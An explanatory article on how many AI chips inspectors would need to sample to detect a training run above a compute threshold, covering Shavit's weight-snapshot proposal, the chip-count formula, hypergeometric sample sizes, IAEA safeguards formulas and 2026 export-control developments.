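# How many accelerators inspectors must read to catch a large training run in a data center

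## What inspectors read, and what counts as catching a run

An accelerator, which people in the field usually call a chip, is a processor specialized for AI work, such as the NVIDIA H100. Data centers house thousands of accelerators, mounted in servers and joined by fast links, and developers use them to train neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training starts from random weights. Software feeds the network a batch of data, works out how each weight should change to improve the output, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The whole process, from random weights to finished model, is a training run. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes, counted in FLOP.

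Governments could use that number to regulate AI development, by forbidding runs above some threshold or requiring developers to declare them. Checking compliance from outside the data center is hard. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observes that a harmful run and a beneficial one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit therefore proposes that each chip keep a sparse record of its activity, and that inspectors read the records of a random sample of chips.

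Large training runs give inspectors many chips to find. Chinchilla, the language model in Shavit's title, took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train. An H100 at its full rated speed does about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a single one would have needed about 18 years. Shavit projects 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP for a model with a trillion weights. That is about 1.47 million H100-days, or roughly 4,000 chips running for a year or 16,000 for three months. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips to finish in weeks or months. They would need many chips anyway, because the weights of a large network do not fit into one chip's memory.

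Suppose a facility has 200,000 H100-class chips, a rule forbids runs above 10^26 FLOP (or, in a stricter version, 10^25), and inspectors want to rule out a run of 90 days. Shavit guesses that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At that pace, reading every chip in the facility would take 200 inspectors a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide, had about 280 active inspectors in 2021.

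Inspectors can sample chips instead of reading all of them because they need only one chip from the run. Engineers split the weights of a large network into shards and place one on each chip, which updates it after every training step. The run's random starting weights, its settings, the data it has processed so far and the order of that data almost completely determine the values in a shard. Even after the crudest rounding, a shard has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible sets of values, so nobody arrives at the same set by accident. An inspector who holds evidence of one shard can therefore demand an account of the entire run that produced it.

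### One read, step by step

The record in Shavit's design is a weight snapshot. At random moments the chip's firmware, the low-level software that comes from the manufacturer, briefly freezes the chip, copies its weight shard to the operator's own storage and computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same file, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing is random because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless set of weights before each snapshot. Storing the hash separately lets the operator keep the weights, which protects trade secrets, and still prevents the operator from later presenting different weights that match the hash.

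A read of one chip then has three steps.

1. The inspector compares the chip's serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, with the number drawn for the sample. A match confirms that this is the right chip and that the operator has not quietly resold it.
2. The inspector retrieves the snapshot hashes from the chip's log.
3. The inspector checks the logging mechanisms for physical tampering, including the one that stops the chip from running unsigned firmware.

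Chips could report their hashes over a network, but an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from someone who examines it afterwards, especially if it is in tamper-evident packaging, so Shavit wants a person to handle it. The inspector can travel to the data center, or the operator can remove the storage drives and ship the server to a neutral site, which may suit an operator who doesn't want inspectors in the building.

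Inspectors must compare the hashes with the operator's declared training history to interpret them. For each run, the operator has to keep a transcript containing the settings (including the random seed), the training data in order, and copies of the full weights saved during training. The operator identifies the transcript that belongs to each hash. Both sides then go to a small cluster of computers that they both trust and that has no outside connection. There the inspectors pick a few stretches between consecutive saved copies of the weights, have the cluster repeat the training for those stretches, and check whether each result is close to the later copy. They cannot require an exact match, because hardware noise makes even honest repetitions differ. If the transcript passes this check, inspectors can use it to determine the size of the run.

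Operators must also keep transcripts of their small runs, because inspectors can't tell from a single shard whether it came from a small run or a large one. Operators could try to report one long run as a series of short ones, each starting where the previous one stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that inspectors can confirm the starting point.

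A read is a hit if its record shows that the chip took part in the run inspectors are looking for. The clearest example is a hash whose transcript belongs to a run over the threshold. If the operator refuses to produce a transcript, Shavit would treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A chip with signs of tampering also counts as a catch in Shavit's scheme, although it proves interference with the record but not the run itself.

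Some chips used in a forbidden run will yield no hit. A snapshot from before the run passed the threshold is not evidence of a violation, since the operator could have stopped there, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. Other chips may have logged no snapshot in the relevant period, which Shavit's equation for the sample size accounts for.

### Detection probability

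Inspectors who read only a sample can miss a run through bad luck. Suppose that a facility has 10 chips, that a forbidden run used 2 of them, and that inspectors read 3, with a hit certain whenever they read a chip from the run. The first chip they draw is one of the 8 uninvolved chips with probability 8/10. If so, 9 chips remain, of which 7 are uninvolved, and after the second miss 8 remain, of which 6 are uninvolved. The chance that all three reads miss is

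8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 47%.

This is the miss probability. The detection probability is the chance of at least one hit if a run of the stated size took place. It equals one minus the miss probability, or 53% here. Reading 5 chips instead of 3 lowers the miss probability to 22%, and it reaches zero only at 9 reads. The miss probability also depends on the size of the run. If the run had used 5 of the 10 chips, 3 reads would miss it only 8% of the time.

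A detection probability of 53% is the chance, before any chips are drawn, that the inspection will catch a run if one took place. It is not the chance that the operator cheated, and if inspectors read three chips and find nothing, that does not mean there is a 47% chance that a run took place. An operator considering cheating faces a 53% risk of exposure. Shavit has in mind an operator who would break the rule only if it could still appear compliant, and a detection probability well short of certainty may be enough to deter such an operator. Shavit's own calculations use a target of 90%.

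Calculations of this kind, for 10 chips or for 200,000, rest on four assumptions:

- The list from which inspectors draw the sample contains every chip in the facility.
- The draw is random, and the operator cannot predict it.
- Chips stay where they are between the run and the read.
- Each chip's record is honest, or else the chip bears visible signs of tampering.

Inspectors can't select a chip that is missing from their list, however large the sample. Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners that tracks each chip from the factory onwards, similar to the chip registry proposed by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023, so counting new chips at the source looks feasible. Finding chips that owners bought before any directory existed is harder.

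### Chip inspections at the end of 2026

Sampling chips for evidence of training still appears to be only a proposal. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification features, all of which a future agreement would set up.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, inspects chips for a different purpose, to find out whether exported chips are still where they are supposed to be. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against those reported to BIS. This is the first step of Shavit's read, but it proves little on its own, as a 2026 criminal case illustrates. US prosecutors charged three men affiliated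 with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working dummy servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald also advise inspectors to test whether the equipment runs, and they consider a cryptographic identity check on a powered-on chip stronger evidence than a sticker.

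The inspections that US export licences require vary by licence, and little about them is public. In January 2026 BIS (2026) moved applications to sell chips such as the NVIDIA H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions it announced include customer screening by the buyer and independent testing of the chips in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, discussed inspections after delivery when he testified to Congress in July. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that opposes the sales, reports that he said Chinese buyers had to submit to inspections as a condition of purchase but did not say whether any had happened. Nothing in that account suggests that inspectors would look for traces of training.

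For data centers elsewhere, a rule in force since November 19 abolished the Data Center Validated End User authorization, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. That scheme had obliged approved facilities to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, which would have given inspectors something like a chip list. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to data centers providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Much then depends on suppliers knowing who the customers are, though that knowledge would not show what the chips computed. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a data center withholds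 information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

The technology for the first step of a read is fairly well developed. Advanced AI chips carry unique cryptographic keys that can prove their identity, and engineers have built a rudimentary prototype on the H100 that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers servers at known places. On November 30 NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on the server that sends operating data to NVIDIA, with cryptographic identity checks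 for the company's two newest chip generations but not for Hopper, the generation of the H100. A House committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for exported chips, and Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) reports a companion version in the Senate's defense bill.

The other two steps have much less support, and so does the assumption about honest records, which depends on them. Snapshot firmware has to find the weights in a chip's memory, where different programs put them in different places. It also has to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to do that. Transcript checks have a worse problem, because researchers have already fooled an early protocol of this type with fake transcripts, and Shavit leaves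 a provably secure version to future work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that many technologies for verifying AI agreements had yet to be built or stress-tested. They expected that states could probably circumvent both on-chip features and external monitoring devices until research made substantial progress, and they list tamper-proofing for chips and server enclosures among the unfinished work. New designs also wouldn't help with older hardware. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features Shavit's scheme needs, and it may be impossible to add them afterwards.

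## Turning a compute threshold into a number of chips

To decide how many chips to read, inspectors need to know how many chips a forbidden run would have used. They can't observe that number, but they can calculate a minimum because a chip can do only a limited amount of arithmetic in a day.

Regulators already use the formula needed here in the opposite direction, to get from chips to FLOP. In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) explains that developers can estimate the compute behind a model by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the average fraction of that peak they achieved. In one example, a language model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. The Commission assumes that the chips achieve half of their peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, which gives a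 total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Inspectors start with the total, which is the threshold, and solve for the number of chips:

K = H / (a × u × T)

K is the number of chips in the run, H is the threshold in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can do per day at its rated speed, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and T is the length of the run in days.

In the facility with 200,000 H100-class chips, each chip does 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed, so a is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per day (10^15 × 86,400 seconds). Over 90 days at full speed (u = 1), one chip does 7.776 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 12,860 chips, or 6.4% of the facility, and a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 1,286, or 0.64%.

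The shares are small because the facility is very large compared with the thresholds. All 200,000 chips together could do 10^26 FLOP in under six days and 10^25 in about 14 hours. Dividing both sides of the formula by the facility size N gives the share directly:

K/N = H / (N × a × u × T)

The share's denominator is all the arithmetic the facility could have done during the run. If the facility doubles in size and the threshold stays the same, the share halves, and inspectors have to read more chips to find the run.

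### Choosing inputs that favor the operator

Inspectors can look up the threshold and the rated speed, but they have to guess u and T. Underestimating K is harmless, because a sample large enough to find a run on 12,860 chips will find a run on 30,000 even more easily, but a sample planned for 30,000 may well miss a run on 12,860. Inspectors should therefore use the value of each input that makes K smallest.

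For u, that value is 1. Chips in a real run never quite reach full speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Some of their work may also not count towards the threshold. The European Commission lets developers leave out intermediate results that chips calculate a second time to save memory. At 40% of rated speed, the run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,150 chips, or 16.1% of the facility. If inspectors planned for 40% and the operator's engineers then achieved 60%, the run would fit on about 21,430 chips and the sample would be too small. Nobody can exceed 100%, so a sample planned for full speed is large enough for every slower run, though inspectors will usually read more chips than they need to. Shavit also assumes full speed, and that engineers can divide training perfectly among any number of chips.

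Long runs need fewer chips than short ones. The table gives K for three run lengths, with the share of the 200,000 chips in brackets.

| Length of run | 10^26 FLOP, full speed | 10^26 FLOP, 40% speed | 10^25 FLOP, full speed | 10^25 FLOP, 40% speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 38,580 (19.3%) | 96,450 (48.2%) | 3,858 (1.9%) | 9,645 (4.8%) |
| 90 days | 12,860 (6.4%) | 32,150 (16.1%) | 1,286 (0.64%) | 3,215 (1.6%) |
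| 180 days | 6,430 (3.2%) | 16,075 (8.0%) | 643 (0.32%) | 1,608 (0.80%) |

T has no natural limit comparable to the rated speed. A patient operator could do 10^26 FLOP on about 3,170 chips in a year, or on fewer in two years. Inspectors therefore have to choose the longest run they want to plan for, such as the 90 days in the example. This choice matters less than the table suggests if inspectors keep returning, because a longer run goes through more rounds of sampling. Shavit calculates that stretching a run raises the operator's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

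The formula's minimum also holds if operators start with a few chips and add more, or rotate the run through the building. At full speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.157 million chip-days, and no chip can contribute more than 90 of them in 90 days, so at least 12,860 different chips must take part. A run that uses 6,430 chips for the first 45 days and 19,290 for the rest does the same amount of arithmetic, but it leaves inspectors at least 19,290 chips to find. Rotating the run also increases the number of different chips involved.

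A run that stops just above the threshold H leaves almost no snapshots that are evidence of a violation, however many chips it used. Shavit offers two answers. One is to tolerate this gap, because a neural network's error falls at best logarithmically as compute increases, so a run that exceeds the limit by less than a factor of two may not matter much. The other is to set the limit in the rule at half the intended figure. If the rule forbade runs above 5 × 10^25, a 90-day run of 10^26 would still occupy at least 12,860 chips, and every snapshot from its second half would be evidence of a violation.

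### Thresholds now in law

Legislators have already adopted both thresholds in the example, but they attached paperwork and safety duties to them and no ban.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to a summary on Mondaq, and then assess and mitigate the risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

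California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a report on each such model when they release it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

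New York copied most of this. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's text again sets the threshold at 10^26 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The act comes closest to putting a condition on training itself, because large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a model above the threshold in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contact people.

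Whether these duties apply depends initially on the developer's own estimate of its training compute. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer who honestly reports just under 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.3 × 10^25. A 90-day run of that size needs about 1,670 chips, compared with 1,286 for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors should still plan for the lower number, but if they detect a run in this range, the developer may have made an estimation error. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions in the state's law. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify those definitions.

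Inspectors also have to know which compute counts toward a threshold. All these laws add up the compute used over a model's whole development. California and New York include fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards for good outputs). The European Commission includes the making of synthetic training data (text or images that another model produces), unless the data are publicly accessible. If developers generate 100 samples and keep the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Tests of the finished model and failed experiments that only taught the researchers something do not count.

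Synthetic data complicate chip inspections because a chip that generates data holds the weights of an existing model, not a shard of the new one. Suppose a fifth of the 10^26 FLOP went into generating data. The remaining 8 × 10^25 would need only about 10,290 chips for training, and inspectors who expected 12,860 would have planned too small a sample. They could subtract a generous allowance for data generation from H before dividing. Alternatively, the firmware could save snapshots of models in use as well as models in training. Shavit thinks inspectors could verify these in much the same way. If so, a chip that generated data for the run could also produce a hit.

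### Lower precision and faster chips

A chip runs faster when it calculates less precisely, because it can process more numbers per second when each one takes up fewer bits. The figure of 10^15 for the H100 is its speed with 16-bit numbers. (The European Commission's figure is about 1% lower, which would put K at 13,000 instead of 12,860.) Speed usually scales inversely with the number of bits, according to the documentation for *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 therefore does about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and K falls to about 6,430 for the threshold of 10^26.

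Epoch AI understands that the major AI laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training. For the EU's legal threshold, the European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so an 8-bit run reaches the threshold with half the chip time of a 16-bit run.

A speed of 10^15 is therefore cautious for H100s only if the run used 16-bit numbers. For 8-bit training, using it means assuming that the chips reached half their rated speed, the same fraction the Commission uses in its examples. Inspectors who want the sample to cover every possible 8-bit run should put 2 × 10^15 into the formula, which reduces the run's share of the example facility to 3.2%.

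Drafters could remove this effect by giving less weight to operations that use fewer bits. Epoch AI mentions one such measure, total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations by their width in bits. Halving the width doubles the number of operations a chip can do and leaves the product unchanged, so K would be about the same at any precision. A threshold's wording also determines which operations count. The American laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations", which includes training with whole numbers, while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations (FLOP).

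Newer chips reduce K further. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI. The next table gives the minimum number of chips for a 90-day run at full speed. It also includes NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor, at the speed the European Commission uses for it.

| Chip and precision | Operations per second | K for 10^26 | K for 10^25 |
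|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 0.3 × 10^15 | 42,870 | 4,287 |
| H100, 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 12,860 | 1,286 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 6,430 | 643 |
| TPUv7, 8-bit | 4.6 × 10^15 | 2,796 | 280 |

The number of chips implied by a threshold can therefore fall from tens of thousands to a few thousand in two or three hardware generations, even if the law doesn't change. Shavit notes that researchers also find ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so regulators who want to keep catching models of a given capability have to lower H over time, which reduces the number further. If chips became three times as fast and the compute for a given capability fell to a third, the 12,860 chips would become about 1,430. Shavit still expects runs near the frontier of AI development to remain detectable with few samples, because developers keep making them larger.

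### Counting the chips in a real facility

K is useful only in comparison with N, the number of chips on the inspectors' list, so the two have to be in the same unit. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips. This makes different kinds of hardware comparable, but inspectors read physical chips, and the number of those depends on the type. A facility with a capacity of 200,000 H100 equivalents might contain 200,000 H100s or about 87,000 TPUv7s.

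Mixing physical chip counts with H100 equivalents leads to errors. An 8-bit run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2,796 TPUv7s for 90 days, which is 3.2% of the facility's 87,000 chips. An inspector who divided 2,796 by the published capacity of 200,000 H100 equivalents would get 1.4% and plan more than twice as many reads as necessary. Using H100 equivalents throughout gives the right share, because the same run takes up 6,430 of the 200,000, or 3.2%. If a facility has only one type of chip, inspectors can therefore calculate the share from its total capacity and need the physical count only to draw the sample.

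Even the physical count can be ambiguous. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs (its term for these chips) by October 2025, not counting China. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, and Epoch AI explains that Huang counted each die as a GPU, so buyers received 3 million packages. If an operator's inventory listed dies but inspectors calculated K from the speed of a whole package, a run on a tenth of the facility would seem to occupy a twentieth of it. Rated speed also varies within a generation. Blackwell chips in NVIDIA's combined systems, the GB200 and GB300, are rated 10% faster per GPU than the same chips sold on their own. Inspectors should decide at the outset what counts as one chip and use the rated speed of exactly that unit.

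According to the same figures, NVIDIA had by then shipped about 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, outside China. The example facility, with 200,000 of them, would hold 5% of that total. An operator with several such buildings could divide a run among them so that fewer than K chips in each worked on it.

Many facilities will contain several generations of chips. For such cases the European Commission tells developers to use the average speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. That is reasonable for a developer who knows which chips worked on the run, but it would mislead inspectors, who don't know this. Suppose that 150,000 of the 200,000 chips are H100s and 50,000 are newer chips that are 2.3 times as fast. The average speed is 1.325 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which gives K = 9,706 for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. But the operator could do the whole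 run on about 5,590 of the newer chips.

To find the true minimum, inspectors should fill up the run with the fastest chips first:

1. Express the run in terms of H100s. Here that is 12,860.
2. Sort the chips on the list by speed and count from the fastest downwards, giving each chip its speed relative to an H100.
3. Stop when the sum reaches 12,860. The number of chips counted so far is K.

If the facility had only 2,000 of the newer chips, they would do the work of 4,600 H100s. The operator would need another 8,260 H100s to complete the run, so K would be 10,260.

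If 50,000 of the chips are newer, the run could occupy as few as 5,590 chips, or 2.8% of the list. Inspectors can improve their odds by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed, so that a newer chip is 2.3 times as likely to be drawn as an H100. The facility has the capacity of 265,000 H100s and the run needs the equivalent of 12,860, so the first chip drawn has at least a 4.9% chance of belonging to the run, whichever chips the operator chose. Hiding the run on a few fast chips no longer helps, because inspectors select those chips most often.

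## Computing the sample size from the chip count and the run's share

A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP occupies at least 12,860 of the 200,000 chips in the example facility, and a run of 10^25 FLOP occupies at least 1,286. The chance of missing such a run is the same kind of product as in the facility with 10 chips, where three reads missed a run on 2 of them with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%. At the start, N − K of the N chips are uninvolved. Every read that misses takes one uninvolved chip out of the pool, so the top and bottom of the fraction both fall by one. After n reads, the miss probability β is

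β = (N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

Textbooks usually write this in hypergeometric form as C(N − K, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator is the number of samples that avoid the run, and the denominator is the number of all possible samples. For the 10 chips, this gives 56/120, which is again 47%. The formula is exact as long as inspectors never draw the same chip twice.

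There is no neat way to solve it for n, but a spreadsheet can find the answer:

1. Start with a miss probability of 1.
2. Multiply by (N − K)/N, then by the next fraction in the product, and so on.
3. Stop when the result is no larger than the β you are willing to accept. The number of fractions used is n.

For the run of 10^26 FLOP, the miss probability is 51% after 10 reads, 26% after 20, 5.02% after 45 and 4.70% after 46. Inspectors therefore need 46 reads for a 95% chance of detecting the run. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, they need 464. If Shavit is right that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year, one person can do the 46 reads in less than three weeks and the 464 in less than half a year.

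Both numbers hold only if reading a chip from the run always produces a hit, which imperfect records will not guarantee. The formulas also require inspectors to draw chips individually rather than by the rack, because chips in the same rack have probably worked on the same run.

### The binomial form

The calculation becomes much shorter if we ignore the shrinking pool and use the first fraction for every draw:

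β ≈ (1 − K/N)^n

This is the binomial form, which would be exact if inspectors put each chip back on the list after reading it, so that they might pick it again.

The binomial form overstates the miss probability whenever inspectors read more than one chip. It uses 1 − K/N as the chance of a miss on every draw, but after i misses the true chance is (N − K − i)/(N − i), or 1 − K/(N − i). This is smaller than 1 − K/N because N − i is smaller than N. Every factor after the first is therefore too large in the binomial form, and so is the product. For the 10 chips, the binomial form gives 0.8^3, or 51%, when the true value is 47%. Inspectors who rely on it will always read enough chips, though they may read a few more than they need.

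Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

n = ln β / ln(1 − K/N)

The result has to be rounded up, because 4.3 reads means 5. This table contains the answers for five shares.

| Run's share of the facility | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

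From 10% downwards, a run that is ten times harder to find takes about ten times as many reads. That suggests a shortcut. For a small share, ln(1 − K/N) is very close to −K/N, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so for 95% detection

n ≈ 3N/K.

The number of reads needed is about 3 divided by the run's share of the chips. For the run of 10^25 FLOP, this gives 467 reads, three more than necessary. For 90% detection, the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

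The sample sizes in the table depend only on the run's share of the chips, not on the size of the facility. Exact calculations confirm that this works for large inventories. *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, a 2015 conference paper by Wendelberger, computes sample sizes for checking nuclear material at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. If 3% of the items are defective, finding one with 95% probability takes 99 checks, whether the inventory holds 15,000 items or 10 million. The same run still takes more reads to catch in a bigger facility, because it uses a smaller share of the chips.

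### The smallest sample that could work

Inspectors benefit from knowing a number of reads below which 95% detection is impossible. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) proves such a lower bound for spot-checking published AI model files for tampering, and the same argument applies to chips.

Each chip in the facility has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. The run has K chips, so the sample contains nK/N of them on average. The chance of getting at least one cannot be larger than this average, because the average counts a sample with two hits twice and a sample with five hits five times, while the detection probability counts each of them once. Therefore

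1 − β ≤ nK/N, and so n ≥ (1 − β)N/K.

To detect a run with 95% probability, inspectors must read at least 0.95N/K chips, which is 15 for the run of 10^26 FLOP and 148 for the run of 10^25. They actually need to read 46 and 464, about three times as many, because large samples often contain several chips from the run and only the first one helps. The lower bound is exact when the run uses a single chip, because inspectors must then read 95% of the facility's chips to have a 95% chance of finding it.

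The required number of reads therefore always lies between 0.95N/K and 3N/K. No method that gives every chip the same chance of selection could detect the smaller run with 95% probability from 100 reads, so anyone who claims to do so must have extra information about where the run took place.

### The formula from nuclear safeguards

Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have a very similar problem when they check whether a country has removed nuclear material from a store of many similar items, because they can't measure every item. The IAEA's safeguards manual (1982) starts from a goal amount M, the quantity whose disappearance inspectors must be able to detect. For plutonium, M is often one "significant quantity", or 8 kg. *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical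 pool with 2,500 spent fuel assemblies that each contain 2 kg of plutonium. Emptying four of them would yield a significant quantity.

The number of items with something missing is the goal amount divided by the mass of one item, just as K is the threshold divided by the compute of one chip.

| Nuclear store | Data center |
|---|---|
| Goal amount M, such as one significant quantity | Threshold H |
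| Average mass of material in one item, x | Compute one chip can do during the run, a × u × T |
| Number of items emptied, M/x | Number of chips in the run, K |
| Number of items in the store | Number of chips on the list, N |
| Finding one defective item | One hit |

The manual makes the same pessimistic assumption about the adversary. A thief who wants to avoid detection takes everything from as few items as possible, which corresponds to an operator who runs every chip at full speed.

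The IAEA's formula for the sample size is

n = N(1 − β^(1/K)).

The IAEA's formula comes from the same exact probability as the binomial form, but it is derived by taking the run's chips one at a time instead of the inspectors' draws. The sample misses the first of the run's K chips with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, it misses the second with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all K. In the facility with 10 chips, three reads miss both of the run's chips with probability 7/10 × 6/9, which is 47% as before. The IAEA uses the first fraction for all K chips, which gives the approximation β ≈ (1 − n/N)^K, and solving this for n gives the formula. The approximation errs on the safe side for the same reason as the binomial form, although by a different amount (it gives 49% for the 10 chips).

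The manual contains a refinement that removes most of the remaining error. The denominators in the exact product run from N down to N − K + 1, and their average is N − (K − 1)/2. Putting this average in place of N gives

n = (1 − β^(1/K)) × (N − (K − 1)/2).

For the 10 chips, the refined version gives a miss probability of 46.8%, compared with the exact value of 46.7%. It still never understates the exact value.

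In one of the manual's worked examples, a store holds 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg, which equals 75 defective items. For β = 5%, the simple formula gives 469.87, so inspectors check 470 items. The refined formula gives 469. A second example has 360 items with 0.375 kg of plutonium each and a goal amount of 8 kg. The simple formula gives 48 and the refined one 46.

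The manual also uses game theory. The thief picks the items that give the best chance of escaping detection, and the inspectors pick the sample sizes that minimize that chance. For the 12,000 items, the answer is 479, close to the earlier 470. For small thefts, this method gives the formula −N ln β / K, which at 95% is the 3N/K shortcut. The IAEA considers the two methods equivalent for practical purposes.

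*An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, also uses the simple formula, written as 1 − n/N = β^(1/K). It is the first step of a plan that measures successively smaller samples with better instruments. An early Sandia Corporation report, *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, tabulates the resulting sampling fraction, 1 − β^(1/K), for values of K up to 11,000.

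This tabulated quantity is the fraction of the facility's chips that inspectors have to read, and it doesn't depend on N. At 95% detection it is about one chip in 4,300 for a run on 12,860 chips, and one in 430 for a run on 1,286. Because a compute threshold sets the number of chips in the run, inspectors could read the same percentage of chips at every facility and achieve at least the intended detection probability. FAO's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), the international standard for inspecting plant shipments, warns that checking a fixed proportion of each shipment gives uneven confidence when shipments differ in size. The warning applies there because plant inspectors are looking for a given percentage of infested units rather than a given number.

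The nuclear version of the formula assumes that all items in a group hold the same amount of material, which Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, call generally invalid to some extent. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, examine a thief who empties as few items as possible when the masses vary. The number of emptied items then varies too, and so does the sample needed to find one. In a data center with several generations of chips, the chips can differ much more than items ordinarily vary in a production process, so the formula is safe only if inspectors calculate K by counting the fastest chips first.

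### Approximate and exact sizes compared

All the approximations are close when inspectors read only a small part of the facility. The next table compares them at 95% detection.

| Chips in facility / in run | Exact | Binomial | N(1 − β^(1/K)) | Refined version | 3N/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 3 | 63 | 99 | 64 | 63 | 100 |
| 1,000 / 10 | 258 | 299 | 259 | 258 | 300 |
| 200,000 / 20 | 27,821 | 29,956 | 27,822 | 27,821 | 30,000 |
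| 200,000 / 1,286 | 464 | 465 | 466 | 464 | 467 |
| 200,000 / 12,860 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 47 |

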